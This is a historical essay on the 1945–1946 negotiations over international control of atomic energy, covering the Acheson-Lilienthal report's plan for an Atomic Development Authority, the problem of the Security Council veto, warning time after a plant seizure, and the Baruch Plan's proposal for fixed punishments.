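# Postwar Plans for an International Force to Enforce Atomic Control

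## The enforcement problem in 1945 and 1946

Between 1945 and 1948 the victors of the Second World War negotiated over an international body to stop any state from building atomic bombs. The United States proposed the best-known design, the Baruch Plan, in June 1946, and the Soviet Union responded five days later with its own. Over the same period the military chiefs of the five leading powers tried to organise an armed force for the United Nations. Neither effort produced a treaty. The designs differed over who would own the plants and who would inspect them, but all of them faced the problem of coercive capacity, the body's ability to stop a violator by force.

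### Why the bomb looked controllable

Control was conceivable because the bomb depended on one raw material, uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published on 28 March 1946, explained the physics for laymen. It was the work of a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. A bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei and cause a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain one. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but the process needs a fair amount of uranium to start. The board remarked that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Rich uranium ore occurs only under special geological conditions,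 and in far fewer places than oil.

Natural uranium must be processed before it can be used in a bomb. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and less than 1 per cent is uranium-235, which can. One route to a bomb is to separate the two isotopes, although they are chemically the same. The United States did this in huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The other route uses a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element that can be extracted chemically. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State. A controlling body therefore had to worry about only a few kinds of facility: mines, separation plants, and reactors with their extraction plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called work of this kind "dangerous activities". It counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of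 the three main problems of making a bomb (getting the raw material, producing the explosive, building the weapon), so uranium mining qualified even though a mine alone gives nobody a weapon.

An atomic power industry needed most of the same plants as a bomb program. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off heat, which can drive a generator. The board thought some power reactors could be safe in national or private hands if they ran on treated fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. But it estimated that for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, about one kilowatt would come from the dangerous reactors that had made its fuel. Roughly half the power from any large atomic industry would therefore come from plants that could supply bombs.

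A ban on bombs alone would not do much. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described peaceful and military work as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. If a state kept its own plants, its neighbours would have only its promise not to misuse them. They would suspect it of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat first.

Some of the physics was soon out of date. The board set aside fusion, the joining of very light nuclei, because nobody knew how to reproduce the conditions inside the sun on earth, and it claimed only that its scheme would be valid for the next decade or two. By about 1950 the staff of a congressional committee were already writing *Technical Facts of the Hydrogen Bomb Relevant to International Control*, on a weapon that would work by fusion. This weakened the case for control less than one might expect, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission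 bomb to set it off, so the supply of uranium still limited the making of bombs.

### One atomic power and a new United Nations

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, only the United States had the bomb, though Britain and Canada shared the essential knowledge. The Department of Energy history *Negotiating International Control* describes the Soviet attempt to catch up as a "crash effort". In November 1946 the American embassy in Moscow reported on a "gigantic atomic research project" in the Soviet Union.

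Nobody in Washington knew how long the American lead in atomic weapons would last. Some Americans argued that no other country had the industry or experience to build a bomb. Lilienthal's board noted that this view met with wide scepticism, because the basic science was already international. In a paper that the State Department later published, US officials wrote that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time", and they wanted to act before other nations had weapons. Bernard Baruch, the financier who spoke for the United States at the United Nations, said in the June 1946 speech that set out *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that another country might need "several years". He was about right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

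The US government would not surrender the bomb without controls it trusted, partly because American troops were going home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe. Wu (1972) argued in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army, but that the weapon was too powerful to be of much use in the political contests of those years.

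The United Nations was still being set up. Delegates signed its Charter in June 1945, when very few of them knew that anyone was building an atomic bomb. The Security Council, the body responsible for peace and security, held its first meeting in London on 17 January 1946.

### The Security Council's vote

The UN Charter made the Security Council responsible for enforcement. The Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then call on member states to cut trade and communications or, if that is not enough, take military action with forces they supply. In 1946 the Council had eleven members. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were permanent members. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elected the other six for two-year terms.

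*The Security Council*, the United Nations' yearbook chapter on the Charter, describes the Council's voting rule. Any seven votes could decide a procedural question. Every other decision needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members, which gave each of the five a veto. The one exception was that a party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, though not from votes on enforcement.

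If inspectors had caught a permanent member secretly making bombs, that state could have vetoed a finding that any threat to the peace existed or, failing that, a blockade or air strike, even if the other ten members of the Security Council had voted in favor. It could have protected an ally in the same way. The rule was workable, at least on paper, against a violator with no great-power allies, but in 1946 the two countries that mattered most to atomic control both had a veto.

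The Charter also left little room to get around the veto. An amendment needed ratification by every permanent member, so none could lose the veto without consenting. States could defend themselves without waiting for the Council, but only "if an armed attack occurs", and on a plain reading a hidden separation plant is not an armed attack. Baruch told the other delegates that the Charter allowed punishment "only by concurrence of each of the five great powers", and asked them to give up the veto for atomic violations.

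### From the Agreed Declaration to the January mandate

The three governments that shared the secret of the atomic bomb announced their first joint policy on 15 November 1945, when President Truman read reporters a statement he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King (Truman Library, 1945). The statement soon became known as the Agreed Declaration. The three leaders started from the premises that no adequate defence existed against the new weapon and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. They admitted that no system of safeguards would "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against the production of atomic weapons by "a nation bent on aggression", a limitation that applied to every later plan. They believed that only the prevention of war could provide complete protection.

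They nevertheless refused to share industrial know-how until there were "effective enforceable safeguards", since the same processes served industry and war. They offered to share basic science at once with any nation that reciprocated. Their positions were consistent, because a safeguard that cannot stop a determined government may still slow it down or give others notice. But the leaders did not explain what would make a safeguard enforceable, or who would enforce it. They left the matter to a future United Nations commission, which was to work in stages so that success at each would build confidence for the next. They suggested that it start with exchanges of scientists and then survey raw materials.

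The plan needed Soviet agreement, and foreign ministers James Byrnes of the United States, Ernest Bevin of Britain and Vyacheslav Molotov of the Soviet Union discussed it in Moscow that December. The Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), Molotov accepted the American proposal on 22 December with one significant change, which was that the commission should be attached to the Security Council and "work under its direction".

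The ministers argued about that phrase the next day in the Kremlin. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) show that Byrnes was willing to let the commission report to the Council but not to let the Council direct it. He thought that eleven representatives answering to eleven representatives of the same states would only get in each other's way, and that a commission that could only recommend did not need direction. Bevin worried that the British public would think the industrial uses of atomic energy had been forgotten. He suggested that the Council might send the commission special instructions on security matters. Molotov kept returning to his main point, that atomic energy was first of all a security question and that the Charter made the Council responsible for security.

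The communiqué of 27 December, which reached General MacArthur's headquarters as U.S. Army Forces, Pacific's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), set out a compromise close to Bevin's. The Council would issue directions to the commission "in matters affecting security", and the commission would be accountable to the Council on those matters.

The Department of Energy historians regard this as much more than a procedural concession, because most members of the Assembly leaned towards the United States, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. They are right about that difference, but under the Charter only the Council could order force, so a decision to punish a permanent member would have met the veto whichever organ received the commission's reports. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the commission decided by simple majority.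 The Soviet delegate therefore could not prevent the other members from adopting a plan, although his government could prevent the Council from acting on it.

Britain submitted the draft resolution on 6 January 1946 for itself and five co-sponsors, including the Soviet Union, according to the UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946). The Assembly adopted it on 24 January with 47 votes in favour and none against; four members did not vote. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* gave the new UN Atomic Energy Commission four tasks, taken nearly word for word from the Agreed Declaration. The commission was to make proposals for exchanging basic science, for keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, for eliminating atomic and other weapons of mass destruction from national armaments, and for safeguards "by way of inspection and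 other means" to protect states that kept their promises. The mandate did not mention punishment or armed force, and it barred the commission from infringing on the responsibilities of any other organ. Baruch later said that penalties were "implicit" in the Moscow statement, a reading that relies heavily on the words "other means".

### Four parts of enforcement

In 1946, people used "enforcement" for four jobs that are easier to judge separately. The first is removing the opportunity for violations by ensuring that no state has a mine or plant of its own to misuse. The American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own or manage all dangerous activities, mainly addressed this job. The second is detecting violations through inspectors, accounts and surveys. Detection provides warning time, the interval between a detectable violation and the moment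 when the violator has usable weapons. The third is ruling that a violation took place and choosing a response. The fourth is applying force, with troops, ships or aircraft under an agreed command.

A plan can do well on one of these and still fail. A year of warning helps little if the Council is deadlocked the whole time, or if it votes to act but has no forces to send.

Two bodies worked separately on parts of the problem. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada, wrote rules. Its first report covers the chain of production, with chapters on detecting and preventing diversion from mines, refineries and separation plants. None of the report's five parts is about armed force. The commission did consider who would decide on enforcement, but its working committee could not agree on paragraphs that would have denied a violator the protection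 of the veto.

The Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, first met on 3 February 1946, four months before the atomic commission. It was to advise the Council on the forces that states would promise under Article 43 of the Charter, and to direct those forces if the Council used them, but no state ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Charter also allowed the committee to advise on disarmament. The Council could therefore have asked it what closing an illegal plant inside a large country would take, but neither the committee's remit nor the commission's required anyone to ask. In February 1947 the Council set up a third body, for conventional armaments, which could request studies from the Military Staff Committee but had to avoid anything the atomic commission was handling.

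### Chronology, 1945 to 1950

This report takes most of its dates for the atomic talks from Wu but corrects two of them. She puts the commission's first report in December 1947, a year late, and dates the first Soviet test to the day Truman announced it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1945 | Delegates sign the United Nations Charter in San Francisco |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |
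| 15 November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and King issue the Agreed Declaration |
| 27 December 1945 | The Moscow communiqué proposes a United Nations atomic commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
| 3 February 1946 | The Military Staff Committee assembles in London |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal report |
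| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan at the commission's first meeting |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet proposal |
| 31 December 1946 | The commission sends its first report to the Security Council |
| 30 April 1947 | The Military Staff Committee reports on principles for a United Nations force |
| September 1947 | The commission issues its second report |
| May 1948 | The commission's third report records a stalemate |
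| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; Truman announces the test on 23 September |
| November 1949 | The atomic control talks stop |
| 27 June 1950 | With the Soviet delegate absent, the Security Council recommends that members help South Korea repel the North's attack |

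## The Acheson-Lilienthal report: international ownership and early warning

The United States agreed to negotiate on atomic control before it had decided what terms to seek. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes appointed Acheson's committee to work out which safeguards the country needed. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised American science for the war; General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They passed the detailed work to Lilienthal's board of five, which included three men from industry. Chester Barnard ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric. The fifth member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory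 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that developed the bomb. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a retrospective from that laboratory, calls him the report's primary author.

The board worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had first expected only to list some alternatives with their weaknesses. After a month they agreed on a single plan, which they called "a place to begin". Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion without adopting it as policy.

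The board set its own test for enforcement, though it would be unfair to judge the plan as a finished treaty. An adequate plan had to give clear danger signals if a nation moved towards atomic war, early enough for other nations to act "alone or in concert". If the plan collapsed, a country like the United States still had to be about as secure as any other.

### The case against relying on inspectors

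The board soon gave up on a plain treaty ban, which would have relied on promises alone. Most people who had thought about the problem wanted to add inspectors to the ban, and the board started with that idea too. It unanimously concluded, however, that inspection could not provide security as long as governments ran their own atomic plants.

Inspection was difficult partly for technical reasons. The board drew on a study of inspection that a group of Manhattan Project scientists had done for the War Department. Bomb material passes through many stages and can take several routes, and the board found no single stage where outside checks would be reliable enough to make checks at the others unnecessary. Inspectors would have to cover every stage and understand each operation as well as the people running it did. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its staff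 could miss a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a type of separation plant. They did not explain how it was calculated, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the job they described makes a large number believable. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, and would check staff of every rank in person. They would also track where scientists, engineers and probably students were working. Firms would have to expose industrial secrets to foreigners with special privileges, which the board thought Americans would hate as much as anyone. Some officials would obstruct, threaten or bribe the inspectors, others would be accused of it, and each incident could become a quarrel between governments.

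The board also doubted that the right people would apply. Auditing and looking for bad faith gave inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The board feared that the work would attract the kind of man who had joined the prohibition squads of the 1920s.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report was most concerned about rivalry between states. If governments could lawfully build atomic industries, it argued, each would build as much as it could, partly for power and partly to hold a military reserve, and would compete for the few rich deposits of uranium. Suspicion would tempt governments to cheat, just as it would under a plain ban. The amount to inspect and the temptation to evade would therefore grow together, and better instruments or more inspectors would not remove the rivalry that caused both.

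According to Wu's study *The Baruch Plan*, Conant and Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, thought the draft played down the need for inspection, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, though the draft's tone on inspection stayed negative. The recruitment argument has held up least well, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has found professional inspectors, although its job is much narrower than watching every atomic plant of rival great powers. The argument from rivalry, which led the board to its own plan, does not depend on who becomes an inspector.

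### What the Authority would own and run

The board proposed to end the rivalry between nations by handing all dangerous atomic activities to an Atomic Development Authority, a United Nations agency with its own charter and an international staff.

The Authority would own or lease all uranium and thorium deposits that occurred in useful quantities, and it would do all the mining and refining itself. Its geologists would survey the world continuously. They could stop surveying a region once they had ruled it out, but would keep the right to return if new knowledge gave them reason to. The board put this work first because no later stage of production would be safe while governments had their own uranium.

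The Authority would also build and run every separation plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity, and it would eventually take over Oak Ridge and Hanford. The reactors would give off a great deal of heat, which the Authority could supply to the host country as steam, or as electricity at the power station. It could then let the country decide how to distribute it.

Governments and companies could do safe work under licence. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had denatured by mixing in another isotope, which made it hard to use in a bomb. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit its design for approval. The board thought that even a dozen such reactors in one country would produce too little material for a weapon. Power reactors needed more care, because a reactor with fresh uranium or thorium in it makes new explosive material. The Authority would make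 sure that the design left no place to insert either, and it might require iron or lead parts that nobody could remove. Its engineers would visit often to give technical help and would see what was going on.

The Authority would also have a monopoly of research on atomic explosives, even though the plan aimed to abolish atomic weapons. The board reasoned that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as the science advanced, and that only an agency at the front of the field would notice in time. For instance, the separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but no law of nature required that. If somebody found a way to build a small one, the Authority had to know first. An organisation that did research and built power stations might also attract scientists who would never join a police force.

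People who knew mining resisted the report's proposals on ore. Wu reports that Searls, the mining engineer on Baruch's staff, did not believe the Authority could manage every source, and that a mining executive warned Baruch of trouble over wages and mixed nationalities. John Hancock, also on the staff, pointed out that uranium can be a by-product of mines that a country's economy depends on, and thought such a country would refuse to give them up. Baruch's final proposal softened ownership of the mines to "dominion", and the Soviet government rejected foreign ownership of any kind.

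Uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than the board had hoped. In 1946 people knew of only a few rich sources, such as Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found so much more that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The board had claimed its analysis would hold for a decade or two, but its view of the uranium supply was out of date sooner than that.

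### Ownership as a method of detection

Exclusive ownership would also have made violations much easier to recognise. Under a treaty that allowed national reactors for power but forbade their use for bombs, finding plutonium at a reactor would not prove a violation, because such reactors produce it. Inspectors would have to show that some of it was missing, or that the government intended to put it into weapons. The government would have an innocent explanation, and other states would argue over the evidence before acting. Under the board's plan, the same reactor would be a violation simply because it did not belong to the Authority, so nobody would have to prove what it was for.

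*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The board applied this rule to the whole production chain, so a national uranium mine would be a "red light" on the day it opened, long before anyone could learn where the ore was going. An ordinary ban would have left such mining lawful. Because mining comes at the beginning of a bomb program, the method promised an earlier signal as well as a clearer one.

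The board accepted that camouflage or a remote site could make any one illegal plant very hard to find. But it argued that a serious program needed mines, refineries, large plants and a great deal of electric power, and that no government could conceal all of them. This seems right for the technology of 1946 but less certain for the future, as the board's own remark about smaller separation plants implies.

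One of the scheme's two gaps concerned places the Authority had no right to enter. It could go where its geologists needed to look and where licensees used its fuel. The board suggested that if the Authority suspected a plant elsewhere, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then "request" that the government let the Authority in. The board admitted that this idea raised many unanswered questions. A government with an illegal plant would presumably refuse, leaving the other states to argue about suspicions again.

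The other gap was the diversion of material from legal plants. Because a licensed power reactor was legal, the Authority could discover a theft of its fuel only through accounts and visits, the methods the board distrusted. The same was true of theft from the Authority's own stores. The board's remedy was for the Authority, as owner, to choose designs and deposits that were easy to audit, a choice an outside inspector usually cannot make. Wu remarks that the board gave little thought to a black market in bomb material. The ownership rule was therefore much better at exposing an illegal plant than a small diversion.

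### Plants in many countries

An international agency still has to put its plants in some country's territory, and the board did not think that the Authority could defend them against that country. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be "little more than a token". The board planned instead to arrange matters beforehand so that the host country would gain little by seizing the plants.

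The charter would contain a systematic plan for locating plants and stockpiles to keep a strategic balance. Each major power would have comparable facilities on its soil. If one government seized the facilities in its territory, the others could turn to those in theirs. The same reasoning applied if the Authority or the United Nations itself collapsed. Security therefore came before economics in choosing the country for a dangerous plant, although the host could decide where within its borders the power would be most useful. The board was happy to let countries bid against one another for the safe power plants.

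The arrangement was also meant to reassure other countries about the United States. With all the large plants on American soil, the board wrote, other nations had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programs of their own. The UN Atomic Energy Commission later adopted the idea. Its second report, of 1947, quoted by Wu, called for distributing plants and stockpiles to minimise the military advantage of a seizure.

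Spreading the plants among countries would remove the American lead by bringing every major power closer to a bomb. A country with no atomic industry would acquire a separation plant or a large reactor that it could not have built for years, along with some citizens who knew how to run it. The board accepted this because it expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

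Nor could the Authority distribute everything. It could move refined uranium between countries, but the mines had to stay where the ore was.

The balance would also take years to build. Until then the existing plants would remain in the United States, and the board pointed out that a breakdown during the transition would leave America in a favourable position. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the start. It estimated that disclosing enough information for the negotiations would save a well-equipped nation at most one of the five years it would otherwise need to build atomic arms. Other governments would gain the protection offered by the spread of plants only at the end of a process in which the United States kept its advantage the longest.

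### Warning time and denaturing

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives as its central estimate of warning time that, after a seizure, "a year or more would be required" before the seizing state could make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war.

The estimate is for a militarily important number of bombs, and the board did not say how soon a state might have its first one or two. Hiroshima had shown what a single bomb could do to a city, so even one or two might have frightened the state's neighbours. The estimate also assumed that the Authority had followed the board's other advice by designing the least dangerous plants possible, keeping stocks of bomb material small, and keeping as much of the material as practicable either denatured or too dilute for weapons. A state that seized an explosives laboratory as well as a plant would presumably have needed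 less time.

Denaturing attracted much public attention, some of it too hopeful. Newspaper readers could easily conclude that scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. Groves called together a group of leading Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board, and the Department of State (1946) released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report.

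The scientists explained that the added isotope, such as uranium-238 mixed into uranium-235, belongs to the same element as the explosive, so no ordinary chemical process can remove it. Recovering the explosive would require a separation plant of the general type at Oak Ridge, though a smaller one. The scientists thought it would probably take between one and three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs.

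The scientists then heavily qualified the idea of denaturing. In some cases a denatured explosive would still explode, with its effectiveness reduced "by a large factor". If a separation plant already existed, the delay would shrink to some months, so it would be unwise to count on as much as a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. Control based on denaturing alone would not be safe, and they noted that the board had never claimed it would be.

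| Breach | What other states might notice | Estimated delay | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state seizes the Authority's plants | The seizure itself | A year or more, for enough weapons to influence a war | *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* |
| A state diverts the fuel of one licensed power reactor | The reactor shuts down and new plants go up | Two or three years, for a small number of weapons | Barnard and colleagues |
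| A state builds a plant to purify denatured material | Construction of the plant | One to three years, for a significant number of weapons | Department of State |
| A state purifies denatured material in a plant that already exists | Possibly very little | Some months | Department of State |

The caveat about existing plants was a problem for the board's scheme, under which the Authority would put dangerous plants, including separation plants, in the territory of several powers. A government that seized a separation plant could use it to purify any denatured uranium within reach, so the delay from denaturing would be closer to the "some months" of the April statement than to a year. This does not refute the board's estimate, which did not rest on denaturing alone, but it makes small stocks and careful plant design much more important. It also suggests that spreading out the plants, which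 kept the powers evenly matched, would have shortened the warning each could expect from the others.

Baruch told the United Nations in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Wu wrote in 1972 that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated it in practice. That criticism is too strong for uranium, since most power reactors run on uranium with too little uranium-235 for a bomb. It is fairer for plutonium, which can still be used in weapons even when it contains a good deal of the unwanted isotope.

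### After a seizure

The board wrote that interference with an international plant would call for "immediate international action or countermeasures", and elsewhere it referred to "counter-actions" and "all possible measures of defense". It did not list penalties, set out a procedure for ruling that a violation had taken place, or propose any armed force beyond the token guard. It named the Security Council as a possible overseer of the Authority, in the way that committees of Congress review the budgets and conduct of American agencies, but did not discuss the veto.

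The omission was partly deliberate. The consultants thought that questions about the agreement of other nations belonged to the negotiations, and they said openly that they had left many questions alone. They also argued that other states could protect themselves without sanctions if a seizure was obvious to everyone, brought no immediate advantage and left others a year to respond. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that such a signal would give the United States time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

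If one state seized plants, the remedy was for the other powers to do the same. Summerscales's description of the report as "trust-based regulation" seems to miss this. The board hoped states would act in good faith, but it also planned for bad faith, and its safeguard was that the arms race would then resume from a roughly equal start. The Authority itself would have had no means of coercion.

Hancock discussed the report with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946 and came away doubting that Americans would make an atomic attack because some foreign nation "gets off the reservation". He called this the crux of the issue. He wrote in his memorandum that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, yet the other countries had not prepared. The board could have replied that a seized plant is much more dramatic than gradual rearmament, which is why it wanted signals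 that were "clear, simple, and vivid". But on Hancock's account, the countries of the 1930s had lacked the will to act on what they knew, and a clearer signal would not have given them that will.

If the Soviet Union had seized the plants on its territory once the plan was in full operation, the guard could not have stopped it, and a Soviet veto would have blocked any enforcement by the Security Council. The other powers could have gone to war within the year, but they would already have given up their own atomic weapons and would have been fighting the largest army in Europe. More probably, they would have taken over the plants on their own territory and started making bombs.

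How well that worked would depend on how quickly each government acted. If every power needed twelve months from seizure to a useful stock of weapons, the Soviet lead would equal the time the others spent deciding. Secret preparation could extend the lead. If Soviet engineers had prepared for the later steps and needed only nine months, and the other governments hesitated for three, the Soviet Union would be the only atomic power for six months. A longer warning time would not shorten this lead unless the other states used the extra time to intervene or catch up. In a crisis, every government would know that the first to move would gain the lead, and a frightened government might seize its plants because it expected a rival to do so.

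Still, the board's defence is partly convincing, because a government that expected its rivals to respond within days would gain very little from a seizure and would lose the treaty's protection. The plan could therefore discourage a cautious great power, although it had no means of stopping a government determined to go ahead.

The defence works better against a small state acting alone. If Belgium had expelled the Authority from Shinkolobwe, it would have had excellent ore but no plant to turn it into explosive. Building the plants would have taken years, during which any of the great powers could have cut off Belgian trade or occupied the mine. Even if they had quarrelled and responded slowly, they would probably have been quick enough. If the small state had seized a working plant, a year would still have been ample time for a stronger country to intervene, if one was willing.

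A small state with a powerful ally would have been harder to deal with. The Jáchymov mine was in Czechoslovakia, which came under communist rule in 1948. If the Czechoslovak government had closed the mine to the Authority with Soviet support, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Security Council, and any country that sent troops would have risked war with the Soviet Union. Spreading plants among different countries would not have helped Czechoslovakia's smaller neighbours either, unless they had plants on their territory to take over. The board promised that "the major powers" would have no need to feel insecure, but other countries would have depended on one of those powers to act for them.

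## The Baruch Plan: fixed punishments and no veto

Hancock doubted that a clear warning would make governments act, and Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 reads as an attempt to address that doubt. Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority much as Lilienthal's board had designed it, but he added punishments that states would fix in the treaty and asked that no permanent member be able to veto them. Summerscales also credits him with adding mandatory inspection, which is misleading. The board's plan already included inspectors, and Baruch agreed with the board that international operation of the plants would reduce their work.

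### How punishment entered the plan

Baruch took office on 6 April 1946, the day after Oppenheimer had talked the report over at his home. Most of Baruch's advisers came from business, including the investment bankers Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Oppenheimer's view that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the existing Russian one. Oppenheimer still wanted the United States to make an honourable offer, because the reply would show whether the Russians had the will to cooperate. On that view, a treaty hardly needed a list of penalties, because if the Soviet Union refused or cheated, the Americans would know it was unwilling to cooperate and could respond. Hancock had no such confidence. If a treaty fixed the response beforehand, governments would at least have promised it while they were calm.

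The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations*, a collection of official papers, lists the exchanges that followed. Lilienthal's board wrote to Baruch in May. Hancock drafted a statement, and he and Acheson each sent Secretary of State Byrnes a memorandum. Baruch then sent a memorandum to Truman, who approved the American position on 7 June, a week before the speech.

On 24 May Baruch had also written to seven of the country's most senior officers: Generals Eisenhower, Spaatz, MacArthur and McNarney, and Admirals Leahy, Nimitz and King. He asked for ideas on controlling atomic energy and outlawing war. Their advice probably came too late to be the source of the punishment clauses. The collection is arranged by date, and the replies from Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower come after a paper of 8 June, by which time Truman had already given his approval.

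Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, nevertheless reached a similar conclusion about the veto in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army*. He proposed to outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war, except when a majority of the Security Council authorised it in retaliation for an unlawful use. He saw that this meant repealing the veto on "this one particular problem", and he expected agreement to be difficult. But he thought that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate if retaliation in kind were practically certain. He considered fear of punishment the only promising way to make people want to comply.

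Leahy wanted punishment to be "automatic and certain", but he also wanted a majority of the Council to vote on it, which would make it less certain because six of the eleven members could decline to vote for a war. His scheme did avoid two of Baruch's problems. It punished only the use of a bomb, which could be detected without inspectors, and it left the United States with bombs to retaliate with. Leahy advised against any treaty limiting American production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and a working inspection system had been tested. Baruch wanted to punish states for making bombs, and for much lesser violations, under a treaty that would end with the United States giving up its own bombs.

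### Five offences and "condign" punishment

In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch asked the other delegates to fix penalties for five offences:

1. illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
2. illegally possessing, or separating, atomic material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or held its licence;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
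5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

Most of these offences follow from the ownership rule that Baruch had inherited. An unlicensed separation plant is an offence whatever its owner means to do with the product. Wilful interference is different, because somebody has to show what the offender intended. A district official who kept the Authority's geologists waiting for three weeks might have been hiding a mine or might have lost their papers. The consultants had tried to design a system that avoided disputes about intent, and this offence would have brought some of them back.

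The offences also differ greatly in gravity, from delaying a survey to destroying a city. Baruch wanted the nations to treat violations as international crimes and demanded "condign punishments", meaning penalties that fit the offence. But he did not propose a penalty for any of the five. The punishments were "fixed" only in the sense that states were to settle them before anybody committed an offence. States could make them as serious as they wished, provided that they wrote them into the agreement and made them as immediate and certain as possible. A treaty might, for example, have prescribed dismissal for an obstructive official, a trade embargo for an illegal mine and military action for a seized plant.

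Baruch closed with fourteen numbered "fundamental features" of his plan, on subjects from raw materials to staff recruitment. None deals with punishment, and none provides for a court, a voting majority or an armed force. This is odd in a speech that called for "an international law with teeth in it", and it suggests that the Americans had decided punishment was essential before they had worked out how to inflict it.

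Baruch suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles that the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States were then applying at the trial of the leading Nazis in Nuremberg. Under the tribunal's charter, a person who committed an international crime was personally responsible for it, even if he had been a minister or had acted on orders. Under the same rule, a minister who ordered the seizure of an atomic plant could have been tried, along with the engineer who ran it for him.

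The threat might have made some officials and engineers hesitate to join an illegal project, or given them a reason to report one. But as a punishment, it works best on people whose own government wants to catch them, such as plutonium smugglers. The Allies could try the Nuremberg defendants because they had already conquered Germany. No court could have tried a serving Soviet or American minister unless his government handed him over or lost a war. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by the American adviser John Ross, records that Acheson drew the same distinction in November 1946 when he rejected the popular comparison with the opium trade. Governments could readily punish opium smugglers, who were individuals, but the violators of an atomic treaty would be states, and nobody could expect states to police themselves.

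### The veto and the 12 months

Baruch told the delegates that the question of punishment went "straight to the veto power". He demanded an end to the veto only on atomic energy, so the permanent members would have kept it in every other kind of dispute. Even this limited exception would have allowed other governments to order military action against a permanent member. The exception could work only if it covered both the finding of a violation and the vote on the penalty.

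Under the Charter, a permanent member can refuse its consent each time the Council proposes to act. Under Baruch's proposal, which fixed the penalties beforehand and removed the veto, it would have consented once, by ratifying the treaty, to penalties that it might later suffer itself. Baruch did not say how many votes a decision would then need. With either Leahy's simple majority of six or the Charter's usual seven, the Soviet Union and a single ally could not have blocked a decision. The United States would have lost its veto too, but in 1946 it had enough friends on the Council that it did not need one.

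Baruch justified this change by saying that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." A country that began from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. But once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The interval would be "all too short" for a long discussion of what to do.

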